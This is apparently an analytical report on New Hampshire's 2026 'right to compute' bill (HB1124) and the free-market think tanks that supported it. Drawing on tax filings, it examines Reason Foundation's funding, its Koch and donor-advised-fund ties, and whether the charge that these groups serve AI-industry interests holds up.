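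Under the bill described in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), no state or local body could restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources unless the restriction was "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". NetChoice identified this test as strict scrutiny, the standard American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights such as free speech. Governments often lose under this standard, which requires an interest "of the highest order" and no less restrictive way to achieve it.

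The bill gives four examples of interests that qualify:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under an AI system's control has a risk management policy
- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances from data centres

"Computational resources" covers nearly any tool, digital or analog, that helps process, store or use information, so a school district might have had to defend a phone ban under strict scrutiny.

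In *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, Morabito (2026) told the committee on ALEC's behalf that the bill moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. The bill would write permissionless innovation into law, with a stricter test than Thierer's, because officials would also have to show that no milder rule would be enough.

The wording comes from the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes ALEC's model as essentially identical to the Montana law. In it, Thierer says he had no part in writing the original bill. New Hampshire's sponsors adopted most of ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, including all four examples, but broadened the right. ALEC's test applies to government actions that restrict computing and infringe "fundamental rights to property and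 free expression". New Hampshire's would have applied to any restriction on lawful use, and the sponsors added privacy to the protected rights. They also kept ALEC's definition of "government action", a term that appears nowhere else in their bill.

Reason Foundation's comment *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) praises the bill but objects to the nuisance example. The foundation feared that a town might approve a data centre, hold an election, and then declare the building a public nuisance. It proposed requiring officials to raise nuisance objections before they approve a data centre and barring them from reopening the approval on those grounds.

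Three months earlier, Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) made much the same complaint about an Ohio bill. It also raised the concern that a vague clause on AI-generated content would let the state punish AI companies for what their users did. New Hampshire's HB 1124 aims its deepfake clause at the person who distributes the material, which probably explains why the foundation raised only the nuisance issue there.

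A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a building has a fair claim to some protection if local officials change their minds. But nuisance law covers harms such as noise and vibration, and neighbours may not know how loud the cooling is until the fans are running. The amendment would make officials predict those harms and would remove a remedy once the harms appeared. This is awkward for a foundation that prefers to wait for evidence of harm and then rely on existing law. The comment also leaves unclear whether neighbours could still bring their own nuisance suits.

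The amendment is evidence that Reason Foundation read the bill for itself. ALEC's witness had cited the nuisance clause as proof that the right was no "blank check", but Reason Foundation wanted to narrow that clause. On this point, its position was more favourable to data-centre owners than ALEC's.

Reason Foundation described HB 1124 as similar to legislation "passed in other states". But New Hampshire would have been only the second state to pass such a law, after Montana, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter that ALEC's lobbying affiliate sent to the state Senate in April. Reason Foundation also told legislators that the bill would give innovators "an avenue for redress", but the text has no section on remedies, so a company would have had to work out for itself how to bring a challenge. Later legislatures could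 have repealed the law or written exceptions to it, so it would mainly have restrained towns and state agencies.

The House committee approved the bill 15 to 0, and the full House passed it on a voice vote on 11 March, according to New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 96 public submissions against the bill and 11 in favour. On 14 May the Senate sent the bill to interim study, and it did not become law, despite the committee's unanimous vote and the backing of three well-organised supporters. Nothing in the record suggests that the Senate took up Reason Foundation's amendment.

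### Shared staff and a shared magazine

HB 1124 is among the bills on the staff page of Caden Rosenbaum, who now runs Reason Foundation's technology policy. The foundation's name is on none of the seven documents, but Rosenbaum signed the Texas letter on behalf of the Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Utah where he worked before joining the foundation. He had also worked at TechFreedom, which signed the letters on SB 1047 and RAISE.

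Moves like this are common among the groups. James Czerniawski signed the Texas letter for Americans for Prosperity and both 2026 letters for the Consumer Choice Center. Canyon Brimhall worked at Mercatus and the Competitive Enterprise Institute before joining R Street, according to Lawfare's *Canyon Brimhall*. Kevin Frazier was still a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute when Cato Institute (2026) announced him as an adjunct research fellow. Some people also move between think tanks and trade associations. Jennifer Huddleston of Cato previously worked at Mercatus and NetChoice, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Jennifer Huddleston*.

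Free-market technology policy is a small field, with only a dozen or so likely employers for an analyst who wants to stay in it. Analysts' moves between these groups help explain why the groups' arguments can sound so alike without coordination. The moves are poor evidence that one group directs another, since people tend to apply to organisations they already agree with.

Reason magazine publishes and quotes people from the same circle. On 13 August 2024 it published a TechFreedom article against SB 1047, two weeks before TechFreedom signed the veto letter. *The NO FAKES Act Threatens Free Speech Online*, a TechFreedom paper, lists the article as related work. The magazine has also quoted Chilson on state AI laws and carried an essay by one of Thierer's Mercatus colleagues. A group that could not get Reason Foundation to sign a letter could still reach readers through the foundation's magazine,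 though publishing an outside writer does not commit the magazine to that writer's view, let alone the foundation's policy staff.

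## What the funding records show, and the charge of industry alignment

The charge that free-market groups speak for AI companies is mainly about money, and Reason Foundation's donors are only partly known. The donors identified in tax records include several family foundations and parts of the Koch network, but no AI companies. Much of the foundation's recent income, however, came through funds that hide the original donor.

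### How to trace a donor

An American charity reports its large donors to the tax authorities with its annual return, Form 990, but can leave their names out of the public copy. Stand Together Trust is a grant-maker in the Koch network. In its *2024 Form 990 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025), the donor pages are blank and marked "not subject to public disclosure".

Even the confidential list can omit large donors. A charity with broad public support has to list only donors who gave at least $5,000 or 2% of its contributions, whichever is greater. If Reason Foundation qualifies, its threshold was about $410,000 in its latest financial year, so a company could have given $400,000 without appearing on the list.

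Private foundations have less privacy because their tax return, Form 990-PF, is public and lists both their grants and their contributors. For example, the Charles Koch Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for 2024 lists a Charles Koch trust as the source of a $44,958 gift. Researchers therefore search funders' returns for grants to the group they are studying. KochDocs' *990s from Charles Koch's Network of Foundations and Organizations* collects returns for this purpose.

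Donor-advised funds make it hard to trace a think tank's money to the original donor. A donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and later advises it on where the money should go. The sponsor's tax return lists the grant to the think tank but not the person who recommended it. DonorsTrust, a sponsor popular with conservatives and libertarians, paid out $284 million in grants in 2024, according to its own return (GuideStar, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*).

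Companies can also give directly from their own budgets, and those gifts don't appear on any foundation's return. This method is therefore much better at finding foundations than companies, which is a serious weakness when the question is about AI companies.

### Who pays for Reason Foundation

Reason Foundation had revenue of $22.8 million in the year to September 2025, according to Siviq's *The Reason Foundation*, which reproduces the return filed in February 2026. Contributions made up 90% of it. ProPublica's *The Reason Foundation* lists revenue of $15.5 million two years earlier and $8.1 million in 2011.

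This money pays for the magazine as well as the policy staff. In the year to September 2023, the foundation spent $8.9 million on its magazine and video journalism and $5.9 million on its main policy programme, according to the return on GuideStar. It described the policy work as covering pensions, schools, transport and drugs. It mentioned AI once in describing its programmes, in reference to a podcast that uses AI to simulate the magazine's editor-in-chief reading articles aloud.

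The Center for Media and Democracy, a left-leaning watchdog, searched tax filings for the foundation's funders. SFOF Exposed lists the five largest totals. The yearly averages below are each total divided by the number of years it covers.

| Funder | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle Freedom Trust | $10,475,100 | 2006–21 | $655,000 |
| Dunn Foundation | $8,825,000 | 2002–21 | $441,000 |
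| DonorsTrust | $4,120,975 | 2010–21 | $343,000 |
| Sarah Scaife Foundation | $3,675,000 | 2012–21 | $368,000 |
| Stand Together Fellowships | $2,852,569 | 2015–21 | $408,000 |

The five averages add up to about $2.2 million a year, or 15% of the $15.2 million in revenue on Reason Foundation's 2021 return. Rebecca Dunn of the Dunn Foundation, one of the five funders, is also a Reason Foundation trustee.

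Stand Together Fellowships, formerly the Charles Koch Institute, is the Koch entity in the table. Its $408,000 a year is 2.7% of Reason Foundation's revenue on the 2021 return, which covers the year to September 2022. That probably understates the share, because Reason Foundation was smaller in the earlier years. Over the seven financial years to September 2021, the grants come to 3.1% of its revenue. The Charles Koch Foundation gave another $1,724,191 between 2009 and 2021, according to SourceWatch, the watchdog's online encyclopedia. Spread evenly over those years, that would raise the Koch share to about 4%.

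Between 1985 and 2015, the David H. Koch Foundation also gave about $1.5 million, and the Claude R. Lambe Foundation, another Koch family charity, gave $857,000. Any Koch money that went through DonorsTrust would be additional, and outsiders cannot count it. Even if the Koch share were twice the 4% estimate, the network would still be a fairly small funder.

The larger problem with these totals is that they stop in 2021. DonorsTrust gave Reason Foundation $5.2 million in 2023 and $5.0 million in 2024, according to Siviq's copies of its returns. Each grant exceeded the total the watchdog had found from DonorsTrust over the previous twelve years. The 2024 grant equals more than a fifth of the foundation's annual revenue. Thomas Beach, a trustee and former chairman of Reason Foundation, is also a director of DonorsTrust, although donors normally recommend the grants in a donor-advised fund.

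Vanguard Charitable, which also sponsors donor-advised funds, gave the foundation $3.6 million between 2021 and 2023, according to Grantable's *The Reason Foundation*. Grantable puts all grants to the foundation since 2020 at $7.9 million, less than DonorsTrust gave in two years, so its total clearly leaves out a lot of money.

The public cannot tell whether the DonorsTrust money came from one person or hundreds. Reason Foundation may well know, because a recipient can know who a donor is even when the public does not. A group that knows who provides a fifth of its budget has a reason to keep that person happy.

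### Koch ties across the coalition

Reason Foundation's tax returns for 2014, 2015 and 2016 list David Koch as an unpaid trustee. He died in 2019. Brian Hooks, who runs Stand Together and is a director of the Charles Koch Foundation, joined the board in March 2021. So the Koch network still has a representative on the board, but the board has 21 voting members.

Among the allied groups, Americans for Prosperity has by far the closest tie to the Koch brothers, who founded it and whose network it still belongs to. The Cato Institute's relationship with them dates from its founding and has at times been hostile. Charles and David Koch sued over control of the institute in 2012 and settled that year. Cato's revenue is about three times Reason Foundation's, at $69.2 million in Cato Institute's *Form 990* (2026). DonorsTrust gave Cato $1.2 million in 2024, less than 2% of its revenue, so Cato depends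 on DonorsTrust far less than Reason Foundation does.

The Mercatus Center's funding is harder to assess. In 2024 the Charles Koch Foundation gave $23.7 million, 37% of all the grants it paid that year, to the George Mason University Foundation. Mercatus is only one of the university's programmes that have taken Koch money, and the Koch foundation's tax return does not show how much of the grant each received.

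The R Street Institute has smaller known ties. SourceWatch's *Stand Together Fellowships* lists it as a partner of the fellowship programme, along with Mercatus and Reason Foundation. Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce* reports that the chamber gave R Street $100,000 in 2024. The Abundance Institute's clearest link is Neil Chilson, who used to work at Stand Together.

The Charles Koch Foundation's 2024 grants list does not name any of the six groups. This is weak evidence of distance from the Koch network, which gives through several organisations. KochDocs errs toward overstating the connection. It puts Reason Foundation, Cato, Mercatus and Americans for Prosperity on a single list of groups that Koch money controls or has funded, without distinguishing the group the Kochs created from the one that got perhaps 4% of its income from them.

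### Grants for AI work and gifts from companies

No known grant to Reason Foundation was earmarked for AI. The DonorsTrust grants were "for general operations", which suggests they had no specific purpose, because DonorsTrust records one when a grant has it. In 2024, for example, it gave Texas A&M's foundation $5 million for a centre on the structure of the Constitution.

The Charles Koch Foundation's grant labels are nearly useless by comparison. Its 2024 list describes every grant as "General operating support", including one to a London university that another page of the same return describes as "programming support". With labels this generic, the absence of the words "artificial intelligence" is very weak evidence that no grant funded AI work.

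Reason Foundation accepts money for particular subjects. In 2022 the Gates Foundation awarded it $900,117 for work on how states fund the education of disadvantaged students. An openly earmarked AI grant from a large foundation would leave a similar record.

Reason Foundation has also taken money from companies, and it lists corporations among its contributors. SourceWatch quotes a 1994 directory by the Advocacy Institute, an anti-smoking group, as reporting that the tobacco company Philip Morris gave at least $10,000 in 1993. SourceWatch also says that the GEO Group Foundation, the charity of a private-prison company, began supporting Reason Foundation in 2012. The foundation's writers have argued against restrictions on tobacco and in favour of private prisons, so critics have some grounds for suspicion. But Reason Foundation had been promoting privatisation for decades before 2012, so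 GEO's charity probably gave because it liked what the foundation already published.

AI companies' disclosures can supply some of the information missing from tax returns. Google publishes a list of outside groups that its US policy team supports, and The Guardian reported in October 2019 that Cato and Mercatus were on it. The list gave no amounts. Google has many interests in Washington, and nobody was debating frontier-model laws in 2019, so the list is evidence that these groups had a relationship with a technology company, not that they were paid to take a position on AI.

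### The charge and who makes it

The charge is that the groups argue for light regulation because of money from AI companies. Its premises are that these companies gain from light regulation and that they fund some of the groups or campaign beside them.

Both premises are at least partly true. Technology trade associations sign many of the same letters as R Street, the Abundance Institute and Americans for Prosperity. Reason Foundation does not sign those letters, but SourceWatch lists its vice president for policy, Adrian Moore, as an adviser to a task force of ALEC, whose members include companies.

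Donors look for groups that already agree with them, which would produce the same pattern of gifts and arguments, so the pattern doesn't show that the gifts shaped the arguments. Better evidence would be a group that changed its position after a gift, or an analyst who lost a job for opposing a donor. Nothing like that is on record for Reason Foundation's AI work.

Most critics of Reason Foundation focus on subjects other than AI. The Center for Media and Democracy writes about the foundation's Koch money, its pension work and its support for private prisons. In July 2016, nineteen US senators gave speeches against 32 organisations with links to fossil-fuel interests, including Reason Foundation. These critics have documented real relationships with Koch, tobacco and prison interests, but extending the charge of industry alignment to AI would require evidence about AI.

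Critics of federal preemption rarely mention Reason Foundation. In 2025 Representative Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, criticized the bill and its sponsors when she called the proposed moratorium on state AI laws a gift to Big Tech. The headline of an article on R Street's website about the letter against the CHAT Act calls the signers "tech-backed think tanks". That description fits R Street and the Abundance Institute better than Reason Foundation, which is not known to have signed.

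### Testing the charge

AI money cannot have created the groups' beliefs, which are much older than the AI industry's interest in them. Thierer published the case for permissionless innovation in 2014, and Reason Foundation has opposed regulation of many other industries since 1978.

Funding could still affect how much the groups publish and on what. Reason Foundation's revenue rose by half in the year to September 2024, shortly before its staff wrote their main papers against AI laws. The extra money may have paid for some of those papers. It may equally have gone to work on pensions or to the magazine, and the public returns do not show which. Funding more plausibly influences the groups' priorities than their conclusions, though influence over priorities is also harder to detect.

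Reason Foundation and R Street have also taken positions that conflict with those of large AI companies, which a hired advocate for the industry would be expected to avoid. Reason Foundation has criticised the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores to check users' ages. Meta has lobbied for laws of this kind, which would put the burden on Apple and Google, so opposing the bill displeases one large AI company and pleases another. R Street opposed the NO FAKES Act, which OpenAI and Google's YouTube supported. The groups' long-standing views on privacy and free speech explain both positions better than the interests of the AI industry do, since AI companies disagree with one another.

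The companies are split on frontier models, too. Anthropic has supported some regulation, while Gulker and Scribner object even to transparency rules, which is further than some companies would go. This is decent evidence that the foundation isn't taking orders from the industry as a whole, but it is no evidence against alignment with the companies that want the fewest rules. The foundation's proposal to protect approved data centres from later nuisance claims would help nearly all the companies.

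### Replies and the counter-charge

The best-documented reply to this sort of charge comes from the State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks that includes Reason Foundation as an associate member. When the Center for Media and Democracy accused the network's members in 2013 of serving their donors, the network's head, Tracie Sharp, told reporters that they were "fiercely independent". That week Jane Mayer of The New Yorker reported that Sharp had told the members in private that "the grants are driven by donor intent" and that donors often have a very specific idea of what they want to happen.

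The private remark is damaging to the network, but it concerned grants given for a specific purpose. Reason Foundation's largest known recent grants were for general operations, so the foundation could decide how to spend them. That counts in its favour, but it gives only limited protection from donor influence, because a donor who dislikes the results can stop giving, and few organisations could lose a fifth of their revenue without cutting staff.

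Opponents of AI regulation also accuse its supporters of serving industry interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that would suit it and hurt start-ups. Others point to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. He is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has funded many of the organisations that advocate AI safety laws.

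This counter-charge has the same flaw as the original. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety research by 2015, and Anthropic was founded in 2021, so the investment cannot explain where the concern came from. It might explain some of the funder's later grants, just as DonorsTrust's clients might explain some of what Reason Foundation chooses to work on. Outsiders can check more about Coefficient Giving, which publishes a database of its grants and whose main donor is well known. Nobody outside DonorsTrust and perhaps Reason Foundation can say who recommended the $5 million in 2024.
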